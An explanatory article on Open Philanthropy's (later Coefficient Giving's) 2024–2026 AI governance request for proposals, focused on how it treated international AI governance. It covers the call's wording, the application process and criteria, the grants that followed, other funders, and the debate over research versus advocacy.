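# Open Philanthropy's AI governance request for proposals: funding for international AI governance

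## What the call asked for on international governance

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco. It works in fields from global health and farm animal welfare to the risks of artificial intelligence, and it recommends grants to donors. It has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to a copy of its home page stored in March 2026 by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, a foundation that Coefficient Giving calls "our largest funding partner" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It also advises other donors, and Coefficient Giving (2025) said in its December newsletter that the new name reflects its role as a funder and adviser to many of them.

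Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety work in 2015, and by May 2025 its programme had made more than 320 grants worth over $450 million (*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Some of that money went to AI governance, meaning the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. On 17 July 2024 the organisation opened a public call for proposals in this field. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (Hazell, 2024) justified the call on the grounds that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm soon, perhaps within 15 years, if people deliberately misuse them or lose control of systems that act on their own. Anyone could submit a short expression of interest, which came before any full proposal. The call closed on 25 January 2026, when Coefficient Giving moved staff time to other ways of finding grants.

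The call covered six subject areas: technical AI governance, policy development, frontier company policy (practices for the firms that build the most capable models), international AI governance, law, and strategic analysis and threat modelling.

### One sentence and one link

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* covered international AI governance in a single sentence, which invited work on "developing and vetting paths to effective, broad, and multilateral AI governance" or on improving "coordination and cooperation among key state actors". The wording is the same in the text that Hazell posted on the first day and in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the version that stayed online after the call closed.

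"Developing and vetting paths" describes research into how states could come to govern AI together and whether a given route would have the intended result. The word "paths" sets a fairly loose standard. Under policy development, Open Philanthropy wanted proposals "in enough detail that they can be debated and implemented by policymakers", but it did not require this of international work. The descriptions of five of the six areas, all except strategic analysis, open with the same two verbs. An applicant could also vet a popular idea and reject it, since the funder listed arguments that a policy would be "unfeasible or unwise" among the research it would pay for.

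Improving cooperation among states is more practical work, which includes meetings, advice to officials and unofficial talks between experts from different countries who do not negotiate for their governments. "Broad, and multilateral" governance suggests many states, while cooperation among "key state actors" could mean only two. A project on a crisis channel between Washington and Beijing would therefore fit the call. Pledges among companies fell under frontier company policy instead.

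The sentence mentions no treaty, institution, country or verification scheme (a way for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it). The United States and China are the obvious candidates for "key state actors", but the call left applicants to infer this. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), a later strategy essay by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, two of the organisation's leaders, singles out both governments as having begun to put AI competitiveness first. The call listed five named examples of eligible work under technical AI governance, but under international governance it offered only "See e.g. here", with a link on "here" and no title or author.

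In the call's opening paragraph, Open Philanthropy wrote that a growing number of experts fear catastrophic harm from AI. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* entry shows that the word "experts" linked to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss AI risks. The link gives a small hint of what the funder had in mind, but it was there to document expert concern and did not define what the international area would fund.

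Other funders have been much more specific. In 2026, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million for work on how "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China, could make AI development safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* proposes specific roles for these countries, such as independently evaluating AI systems and serving as neutral parties in verifying agreements, and includes a section on helping the great powers coordinate. Open Philanthropy's sentence was broad enough to include all of this work but didn't mention any of it, which suited applicants with their own ideas but makes it hard to tell what the funder most wanted.

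### Borders with technology, law and lesser risks

Much of the work that an international agreement would need came under other headings in the call. Tools for checking what a country does with its chips or AI models fit most naturally under technical AI governance, where Open Philanthropy listed compute governance and "privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms". (Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models.) *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify it. A proposal on verification tools would therefore also have fit under international governance.

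The call's section on law also overlapped with international governance. It asked for legal frameworks, concrete legal tools to carry out high-level governance ideas, and sound drafting. It gave liability and antitrust as examples, which are mainly domestic subjects, but a lawyer who wanted to draft a treaty could reasonably have applied, as could someone who doubted that a treaty was the right instrument. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international bodies, treats founding an institution as only one approach among several. Another is for a state to regulate AI developers at home and rely on the effects its rules have abroad.

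A project could cover several areas, but Open Philanthropy excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". It also tied the call to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A comparison of national copyright rules for training data, or a study of AI services in trade agreements, would probably not have qualified, although both are international AI governance in the ordinary sense.

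Open Philanthropy's list of possible catastrophes included human extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI, AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, and technological change so fast that it upsets global institutions and "the geopolitical balance of power". An international project could therefore qualify by addressing instability between states, without showing that it would make any AI model safer.

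### Four types of proposal

Applicants in any subject area could request funding for research, training or mentorship, general support, or some other project. Open Philanthropy did not publish a set of examples for the international area, so the international cases below illustrate what would fit each type.

Under the call, research included policy reports, legal analysis, technical projects and ordinary academic work. Open Philanthropy's suggestions included historical case studies of attempts to manage dangerous or fast-moving technologies. A history of how nuclear inspections won acceptance would have fit. A paper published four months before the call by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, is an example of another kind of research. It sorts current proposals for global AI governance into four broad functions and examines each. It also argues that states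 will have to manage a patchwork of overlapping regimes because their norms and regulations already differ.

Training meant fellowships, courses, workshops and similar programmes, including ones that help people already in government understand advanced AI. A course for diplomats would be an international example. BlueDot Impact's online courses, one of the eight programmes the funder listed as models, come close to this. They have trained more than 4,500 professionals, including some who, according to Coefficient Giving, now work at the United Nations.

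General support is money that an organisation may spend on its own priorities. Open Philanthropy had given it to international work before the call. For example, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, received $1,461,194 to spend over two years. General support is hard to assign to a subject area. The text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* describes a 2025 grant of $11,510,081 over two years to a think tank that works on AI policy and standards, compute governance and international governance. The text does not divide the sum among these subjects or mention the call.

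"Other projects" covered any project with a definite purpose that did not fit the types above. The funder's examples included workshops and conferences, so a series of unofficial dialogues would easily have qualified. A standing project inside a larger institution might also have qualified. In July 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 for one of these, the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, which promotes international cooperation on global-scale AI risks. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative* does not connect that grant with the call either.

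The call did not list advocacy as a separate type of proposal, but general support could fund it. Open Philanthropy offered this support to charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, their foreign equivalents, and 501(c)(4) organisations, which US law allows to lobby much more freely than charities. A group that pressed a government to join an agreement on AI was therefore eligible in principle. Applicants could come from any country, which matters for work that depends on trust between states, but organisations without charitable status under US law faced extra checks, and local rules on foreign money could delay a grant.

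### The sample papers and the reading list

To show what sort of research it valued, Open Philanthropy named seven papers:

- *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*
- *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks*
- *Frontier AI Regulation*
- *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*
- *Secure, Governable Chips*
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*
- *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*

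None of them is mainly about agreements between states. The closest are the study of the semiconductor supply chain, which compares national competitiveness in chipmaking, and the one on governable chips, which covers hardware that could help enforce rules made by one government or several. A separate footnote listed ten recommended background works on subjects such as AI timelines, alignment and safety practices at AI companies. None of those is mainly about international agreements either.

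Open Philanthropy warned that a few examples could not cover the range of its interests and linked to a longer list of research that its governance team had found valuable. The call did not include any titles from that list, so an applicant who read only the page itself saw no example of international research. Open Philanthropy cared enough about the subject to make it one of six areas, but an applicant with a project on chips or model evaluations could see much more clearly what a successful project looked like.

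### The caution behind "vetting"

Open Philanthropy did not explain in the call why paths to agreement needed vetting. The most likely explanation is in its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), where Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the organisation's work on AI governance and policy, set out its thinking.

The post opens with an example from 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Its report, by Ash Carter and others, impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that funded the dismantling of Soviet weapons. By 2013 the programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser took this as evidence that work on governing a technology can have very large effects. He added in a footnote that he was not suggesting that AI arms control should be an urgent priority.

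Muehlhauser hesitated because of what he called "sign uncertainty". Besides the ordinary risk of failing to reach a policy goal, a funder may not know whether reaching it would do good or harm in the long run. He asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or raise it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach.

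He showed the cost of such doubt with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit.

The other has the same 40% chance of success, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 a unit.

The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but each unit of benefit costs double, which can be enough to put a grant below the funder's threshold. A funder that accepts many failures in the hope of a few great successes can tolerate wasted money more easily than harm.

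The argument applies fairly strongly to international agreements. A broad agreement could remove the problem Muehlhauser raised, because it would bind the states that might otherwise benefit from Western restraint. But if one party secretly broke the agreement, the states that kept it could end up worse off than with no agreement. The outcome depends on the proposal's terms and on how well the parties can check one another's compliance, both of which vetting would cover.

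In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals it thought worth achieving. It favoured research into which goals would help, advocacy for the few it believed in, training, and advice to governments on matters such as great-power technological competition. The copy of Muehlhauser's post on the funder's current site carries an editor's note that some of its content may be outdated.

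The 2025 essay is more confident. Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's questions as a description of the early days, and say governments now have many policy levers that they "can and should use right now". They are still substantially uncertain about how fast AI will progress and what different policies would do, so they propose testing several approaches and adjusting. The safeguards they consider valuable include multilateral work, with research on possible international institutions and on ways for countries to coordinate. They also consider it very important that democracies keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. These two aims can coexist, since rivals have often agreed to limit a shared danger while still competing. But a project that asked democracies to give up part of their lead in return for a Chinese commitment would bring the aims into conflict, and the essay gives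 no rule for resolving it.

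## How a proposal became a grant

Open Philanthropy normally looked for its own grantees, and it said on its general page for applicants that it "almost never" funded unsolicited proposals. The call was an exception that gave people the staff had never met a way to ask for money.

Suppose a nuclear engineer and a lawyer at a non-profit institute in Vienna want to study how states could verify compliance with a limit on AI training, such as a cap on the compute used for any one model. The study would take two years and cost $300,000 a year.

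### From a short form to a payment

The Vienna team would begin with an expression of interest. Open Philanthropy advised applicants to spend no more than an hour on it if they already had a plan. It intended to answer everyone, but in most cases without feedback. If the answer was yes, the team would write a full proposal and choose one main proposal type, in this case research. If the staff liked the full proposal too, they would introduce the team to the person investigating the grant.

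Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the later steps as the organisation now carries them out. The investigator asks what the applicants want to do, what difficulties they expect and how they would use grants of different sizes. The plan can change a good deal at this point. Drawing on two and a half years in the governance team, Hazell (2026) writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that an investigator can suggest changes such as expanding one part of the work and shrinking another, or making the second half of the money depend on milestones. The Vienna team, for example, might get funding for its second year only if the first produced a method worth testing.

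The investigator then makes the case to a manager and senior leaders. If they approve, the organisation recommends the grant to Good Ventures or another funding partner, which runs its own legal checks and makes the formal decision. According to Coefficient Giving, more than 99.5% of the grants that its leaders conditionally approved were funded, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request.

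| Step | Applicant's time | Usual or intended wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Up to 1 hour | Up to 3 weeks, often 1 |
| Full proposal | 2–6 hours | Up to 3 weeks |
| Investigation | About 20 hours | 1–3 months, or 4–6 for complex and multi-year commitments |
| Internal approval | Usually none | 1–2 weeks |
| Payment to a US non-profit | Some paperwork | 22 days (2024 median) |
| Payment to a non-profit abroad | Some paperwork | 40 days (2024 median) |

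The total is only a rough guide because the first two rows come from the call and the rest from the general description. If the funder took the full three weeks to give each of its first two answers, the Vienna team would put in about 25 hours and wait four to six months. The wait could reach nine months if the staff treated a two-year study as a multi-year commitment.

### The six criteria

Open Philanthropy judged applications "holistically" against six main criteria. It published no weights but said the first stage depended mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgment.

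A theory of change is an account of how the work would lower the risk of catastrophe from transformative AI. The Vienna team has a good one, since knowing which checks work could make an agreement easier to reach. Its weak point is that it's unclear who would use the findings. Open Philanthropy preferred research with a particular audience and clear limits, and it suggested asking whether any likely findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. The team could pass that test by explaining, for instance, that its results would show whether a treaty needed inspectors inside data centres or could rely on electricity records and satellite images.

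Track record meant past success with similar projects, or other signs of promise. An engineer who had worked on nuclear inspections would have relevant experience, but the team might have published nothing on AI. For research, Open Philanthropy preferred a leader with a history of high-quality work. It would consider other leaders if the project was especially promising and well defined, and said that named advisers with the missing expertise could help.

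Strategic judgment is harder to show in an hour of writing. Open Philanthropy wanted people who decide well under uncertainty or time pressure, show their reasoning and consider how large a problem is. The Vienna team would do better to explain why it would start with the largest data centres, and what might change its mind, than to promise a method for every kind of AI system.

Open Philanthropy fully applied the other three criteria only at the full proposal stage. Under project risks, it asked applicants to identify the most important ways a project could fail or do harm, rather than list everything imaginable. The Vienna study could be used as a guide to cheating. It could also make weak checks look adequate, and a team that ignored this danger would look careless.

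Cost-effectiveness covered both a project's budget and the burden it placed on other people. If a study needed long interviews with chip designers and former inspectors, their time counted too.

Grant size was the most concrete criterion. For a first grant, Open Philanthropy typically preferred $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with a possible renewal once it had seen results. It might add money sooner if a project was clearly succeeding, and it set no fixed maximum. The Vienna study, at $300,000 a year, falls near the bottom of the range. If the team had asked for $150,000, Open Philanthropy would have preferred that the team first try smaller funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund or Longview Philanthropy, and come back if they refused.

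### Applicants outside the United States

The extra legal checks on organisations without US charitable status seem mainly to have delayed their grants. Coefficient Giving reports that in 2024 the median non-profit abroad waited 18 days longer for its money than the median one in the United States, and the median university abroad waited 26 days longer (76 days against 50). The funder does not normally require written reports, but the law sometimes requires them from foreign organisations without US tax-exempt status. These burdens are small compared with an investigation that takes several months. But the medians cover every field Coefficient Giving works in and include only grants that it paid, so they leave out applicants who gave up or whose governments blocked foreign money.

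The preference for existing institutions probably mattered more. Open Philanthropy generally discouraged proposals for new organisations with several aims, and it preferred research done at, or closely with, an established institution. The Vienna team already has a host institution. Someone in a country with no think tank working on advanced AI might reasonably want to found a national centre for research, training and advice to ministers, which is the kind of plan the funder discouraged. That person could still apply with one well-defined project, even inside a new body, or work with a local university. They could also seek fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and manages a project's money.

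There were sensible reasons for this caution, since a new organisation with many aims is hard to judge and can easily lose focus. But broad international agreements need expertise in many countries, and the rule made it easiest to fund places that already had some.

### The other donors

Funding could come from Good Ventures or from more than 20 other philanthropists who were worried about AI and also received grant recommendations from Open Philanthropy. Applicants could choose whether to let Open Philanthropy share their materials, and it said that giving permission made funding substantially more likely.

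These donors could not replace Good Ventures. Each gave far less to the field than Open Philanthropy did, most were interested in only a narrow part of the field, and together they turned down most of what Open Philanthropy recommended. Still, Open Philanthropy estimated in 2024 that they would probably give more than $50 million that year. It estimated that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic AI risk was probably less than $200 million a year. If both estimates were right, the other donors supplied over a quarter of the total. For comparison, Open Philanthropy cited about $10 billion given to address climate change in 2022, though it doubted how comparable the figures were. It concluded that AI governance was still very short of money and that some proposals it liked would go unfunded.

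If another donor had paid for the Vienna study, the organisation's public grants database would probably not show it. Berger (2025) explains in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, partly to avoid taking undue credit. Those donors accounted for about 15% of what the organisation raised or directed across all its fields in 2024.

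### Too many applications

On 16 October 2024, three months after the call opened, Open Philanthropy announced that the number of applications had overwhelmed its staff. It decided to keep the form open and still review every submission, but to reject some applicants it would previously have invited to the next step.

The same form from the Vienna team could have succeeded in September and failed in November. Without feedback, the team could not have told whether the staff disliked the idea or had no time to look into it. Hazell says he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough rejected or left waiting, mostly because too few people were available to evaluate them. He gives no numbers and is describing his job as a whole, not only the call, but his account suggests that a rejection in this period was fairly weak evidence against a proposal.

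When it closed the call in January 2026, Coefficient Giving said that it wanted to put more staff time into finding and filling critical gaps itself. It still expected its giving to AI governance to keep growing that year. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes this approach, in which staff decide what is missing, recruit a founder and help that person start a project. He writes that many critical gaps had not attracted good applications. One project he thinks should exist would build and advocate better technology for verifying agreements. The Vienna study is also about verification, but it would analyze methods, while Muehlhauser was asking for people to build them.

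Muehlhauser says this approach takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. One commenter on his post found the staff shortage puzzling and wondered why Coefficient Giving couldn't hire temporary staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety, moves millions of dollars by hiring people for a month or two to study applications. Muehlhauser replied that nearly all of that fund's grants respond to applications, whereas much of his new staff's time would go into strategy and creating projects. This explains the shortage, but it also means that closing the call made sense only if the projects staff create are considerably better than those applicants propose. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" with the approach but doesn't compare the two kinds of projects.

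The change also poses a particular risk for international work, because staff can recruit only people they know of or can find, while an open form can reach a capable researcher in Delhi or Beijing whom nobody in San Francisco has heard of. Coefficient Giving may be aware of this, since Muehlhauser mentions a China expert as an example of the specialists it hires.

### Larger grants and other calls

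By 2026 the shortage was of people, no longer of money. Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, and more from dozens of other funders. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by Oehlsen, who was by then the organisation's president, described how it now made grants. Staff had shortened investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. They approved a $10 million grant for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety just 12 days after the first conversation.

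The grants have also grown. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks in 2026. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals do not measure spending on AI governance, and Oehlsen does not say how much went to that field or to its international part.

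Faster decisions would help the Vienna team, but the new scale of grantmaking might not. Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That amount would fund 50 studies like the one from Vienna, at $600,000 each. When staff time is the scarcest resource, a small research grant has to be unusually good to justify the hours spent on it.

Coefficient Giving said in January that it would probably open more AI governance calls, but none appears to have opened by early December 2026. Coefficient Giving's nearest equivalent is Project Tailwind, launched in September. *About Project Tailwind* invites founders to create research, technologies and institutions for AI safety, and offers a bounty for successful referrals. This search for people to start ambitious organisations is a change from 2024, when the funder steered applicants away from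 broad new ones. A company or institute that built verification tools might fit, but a two-year study by an existing institute probably would not.

A separate call for training, events and similar work remained open in August 2026. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, listed AI governance and policy among its fields, so a course on verification could qualify more easily than the Vienna study. The closest match came from Astralis Foundation, which Hazell joined after leaving Coefficient Giving. It offered most grantees between $100,000 and $2 million for work on middle powers and aimed to decide within eight weeks. An Austrian study of verification would have suited it well, but applications closed on 23 October.

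## Which international grants followed

Good Ventures publishes the amount, date and purpose of the grants it makes on Open Philanthropy's advice. On some grant pages, it adds that the grant "was funded via a request for proposals" on the responsible governance of AI. This note doesn't give the call's title, but the subject and dates match, and it is the best public evidence that a particular grant came through the call. Only one international project is known to have this note on its grant page.

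### The Carnegie grant

In April 2025, nine months after the call opened, Open Philanthropy recommended that the Carnegie Endowment receive $443,732, spread over two years. According to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*, the money supports a research project on international AI governance under Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie scholar who studies Chinese AI policy. The stated purpose is research on "the international AI governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies", so the project seems to span two of the call's six areas rather than international governance alone.

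The call's one traceable international grant went to Sheehan, whom Open Philanthropy had already funded, although the call was meant to reach people the staff had never met. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy had recommended $597,717 over two years for a project that it described in almost the same words. The new grant provides about $222,000 a year, roughly a quarter less than the earlier grant's $299,000. The funder doesn't explain the difference, and Carnegie may have found other donors or planned a smaller project. The newer sum is near the bottom of the range that the call suggested for first grants.

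Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) records a much smaller grant, of $12,545, for a workshop in Vancouver where machine learning researchers met policy experts. The workshop was about technical AI governance, so it doesn't count as international work, but the grant's description includes the same sentence. Since Good Ventures added the sentence even to a grant this small, it probably did so routinely. If a grant's description lacks the sentence, that is therefore some evidence that the grant came by another route.

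It is fairly weak evidence, though. Open Philanthropy advised organisations it had funded before to contact the person who had investigated their earlier grant, so a previously funded think tank could design a project to fit the call and receive the money without filling in the form. When Coefficient Giving closed the call, it wrote that it was excited about the applications it had funded, but it didn't say how many there were. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* puts the AI fund's total at more than 570 grants, and the funder's public pages don't sort them by the call's subject areas. There may well be other traceable international grants.

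### Ten other grants

The table separates the 2025 Carnegie grant from ten other entries that are, or may be, at least partly international. None of their descriptions mentions the request for proposals.

| Link to the call | Recipient | Amount | Award date and length | International content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Carnegie Endowment | $443,732 | April 2025, 2 years | Main subject |
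| Made before the call | Center for a New American Security, expert group | $101,187 | September 2021, 18 months | Main subject |
| Made before the call | Carnegie Endowment | $597,717 | March 2022, 2 years | Main subject |
| Made before the call | Simon Institute | $1,461,194 | Before July 2024, 2 years | Main subject |
| Almost certainly made before the call | Centre for International Governance Innovation | $300,000 | July 2024 | Main subject |
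| Made later, call not mentioned | Tony Blair Institute | $636,000 | November 2024, 2 years | Not stated |
| Made later, call not mentioned | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 | March 2025, 4 years | Not stated |
| Made later, call not mentioned | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 | April 2025, 2 years | One of three subjects |
| Made later, call not mentioned | Center for a New American Security, AI programme | $8,324,325 | June 2025, 3 years | Not stated |
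| Date not shown, call not mentioned | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Not shown | Runs international dialogues |
| Date not shown, call not mentioned | Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | $110,000 | Not shown | Partly diplomacy |

The grant to the Centre for International Governance Innovation is the only one with a borderline date. Longterm Wiki dates it to July 2024, the month the call opened. Only two weeks of July remained by then, and an investigation alone normally took at least a month, so the grant was almost certainly already under way.

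The four grants that Open Philanthropy made later are harder to link to the call. The most plausible candidate is described in Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives* (2024). The institute, a think tank founded by former British prime minister Tony Blair, received $318,000 a year for papers, roundtables and policy briefings under Jakob Mökander. The grant is close to what the call asked for because it gave a sum in the preferred range to an established institution for a defined project. But the description doesn't identify the grant as funded through the call or any of the work as international.

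The two largest grants look more like renewals. Good Ventures notes that its $11.5 million for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy followed support in April 2024, and that the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, had received support in July 2022. Both organisations could have gone directly to the investigator of their earlier grant.

The eleven entries total about $30.1 million. The three largest, to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Center for a New American Security and Oxford, make up 84% of this. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that money pays for international work, so any estimate of Open Philanthropy's spending on international AI governance depends on a guess about how these three institutions divide their budgets. Excluding their grants entirely lowers the total to about $4.8 million. The traceable grant is 1.5% of the larger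 total and 9% of the smaller one.

### Research, dialogue and diplomacy

Research institutions received most of the money on either count. Research relevant to international agreements can be listed under another heading, as with the Oxford grant. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) describes a new programme in technical AI governance, which will support postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. It doesn't mention international agreements, but the Oxford initiative also published the report on verification by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

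Two grants in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of Open Philanthropy's grants, could be added to the table under a broad definition of international governance but not a strict one. One is $615,000 to the University of Illinois for work on zero-knowledge proofs in AI audits. Such a proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, which could be very useful to a state that wants to prove compliance while keeping its models secret. The other is $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for an initiative on controlling exports of AI chips. Export controls are a matter between states, but they work by denying a rival something and don't require its agreement.

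Unofficial dialogue received much less money than research. The oldest example is a grant made almost three years before the call. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a working group of technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. The group was to study confidence-building measures for military uses of AI, which are steps that make war by miscalculation less likely. Longterm Wiki's entry dates the grant to September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

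The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the call for proposals linked to. Good Ventures describes its two grants to the forum only as support for its "work on AI policy", so they may cover more than the dialogues. Together with funding for the 2021 working group, the two grants come to about $1.27 million, or 4% of the table's total. Meetings are cheap compared with a large research staff, so the small share doesn't by itself mean that the funder placed little value on them.

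There is even less evidence on work with the United Nations. The closest example is the Simon Institute in Geneva, where many UN bodies have their offices. According to Good Ventures, the institute promotes international cooperation on governing frontier AI. Its grant was about $731,000 a year, more than three times Carnegie's. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking group that studies global catastrophic risks, received a far smaller grant, which Open Philanthropy said was for AI policy research and "science diplomacy" in the European Union and Latin America. This is the only entry with a stated focus on Latin America.

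No international grant from late 2025 or 2026 is known, though the funder's newsletters give only a partial view of this period. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy (2025) announced a selection of its AI funding: technical research at FAR.AI, a test at the University of California, Berkeley, of how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks, BlueDot Impact's courses, and a fellowship in technical AI governance at Arcadia Impact. Coefficient Giving's December newsletter and its January one (Coefficient Giving, 2026) listed no new grants.

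Publication also lags behind the decisions. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* dates the Berkeley award to June 2025, five months before the newsletter announced it. A grant approved in the call's last months could easily have gone unpublished until mid-2026, after these newsletters.

A complete list of grants would still leave out rejected proposals. A single traceable international grant might mean that few people applied for such work, that many applied and the staff rejected them, or that other donors funded the best proposals. The field would need training and new institutions if there were few good applicants, but mainly money or grantmakers if the staff had rejected many good proposals. Coefficient Giving has the figures to show which explanation is right, but it has not published applications or spending by subject area.

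### Other backers

Some of the same groups also have other donors. The clearest example is the Safe AI Forum. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two 12-month grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety: $300,000 in 2025 from the foundation's special initiatives and $150,000 in 2026 from its funding for democracy, rights and governance. Unlike Good Ventures, Packard, a large American family foundation, names the dialogues as the purpose of its grants. Together, the two grants equal about 39% of what Open Philanthropy recommended to the forum.

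Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, also funded the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but for a different project. *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant to improve how the US government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI. Founders Pledge is a small funder compared with Open Philanthropy. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* puts Founders Pledge's giving on all frontier AI risks in those six months at just over $1 million.

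The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the call named as another possible source of money, publishes a more detailed breakdown of its decisions. In 2025 it used three panels, one general, one concerned with freedom and one with fairness. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists each panel's recommendation for each organisation. Coefficient Giving could have published a similar breakdown by the call's six areas. The fund also began to offer matching pledges, which add money when a recipient raises donations elsewhere, so a grant from another donor may now be worth more than its face value to some groups.

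The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked for international designs much more directly. Jones (2024), in *Realising Aspirational Futures*, announced two calls five months before Open Philanthropy's. One of them sought designs for global mechanisms or institutions to govern advanced AI, and each successful applicant in either call would receive $15,000. Among the 16 winners in Future of Life Institute's *FLI announces 16 grants for problem-solving AI* were:

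- Justin Bullock, for a global agency to manage projects that aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI)
- Haydn Belfield, for an international AI agency and a joint laboratory on the model of CERN, the European physics centre
- José Villalobos Ruiz, for a treaty that would prohibit misaligned AGI

Villalobos Ruiz worked at the Institute for Law & AI and at the Oxford initiative that later received $5.4 million through Open Philanthropy. The 16 grants of $15,000 each totaled $240,000, a little over half the amount of the Carnegie grant. The institute got several concrete proposals for that money, but $15,000 pays for only a few months of one person's time and can't fund the slow work of testing a design with officials.

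### Research or advocacy

Some critics think AI governance funders pay for too many papers and too few people who press governments to act. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made this case in a series of posts in 2025. Applied to international work, the argument is that designs for treaties and agencies already exist and no government will adopt one without political pressure, so another report adds little. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has a strong reason to agree, because research can take that long to reach ministers.

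The grants only partly support this criticism. Open Philanthropy openly funded advocacy. Its grant list includes $2,320,000 for Global Shield and $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy, both under the title "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". Open Philanthropy said Global Shield would advocate policies against global catastrophic risks, first in the United States and Australia, and counted the grant towards biosecurity as well as AI. It also recommended $3,000,000 over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes "issue promotion" as well as policy research and education.

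These three recipients received $5.9 million in total. The three largest recipients in the table, all research institutions, received $25.3 million, more than four times as much. This suggests that research had the larger share, but the comparison is crude because it leaves out most of the portfolio, and because think tanks that receive general support also brief officials and argue for policies.

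The evidence better supports a narrower criticism, that no known grant paid anyone specifically to campaign for an international agreement, including a treaty to halt AI development, although Open Philanthropy was willing to fund advocacy. None of the three descriptions mentions such an agreement.

The funder's published reasoning makes this unsurprising. In 2020 Open Philanthropy limited its advocacy funding to goals it had come to believe in. That was five years before Green-Lowe's posts, so it was not a reply to him. A halt would raise Muehlhauser's doubt about whether success would do good or harm, because only the more cautious states might observe it.

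Doubt about the goal is a good reason not to campaign for a particular treaty, but a much weaker reason to hold back from advocating measures that would keep several treaties possible, such as better verification tools or a regular channel between governments. Muehlhauser seemed to accept this in 2026, when he wanted someone to advocate verification technology as well as build it. Coefficient Giving was also recruiting a programme officer in December 2025 to strengthen strategic communications in AI governance, which suggests it saw a shortage of persuasion as well as research.

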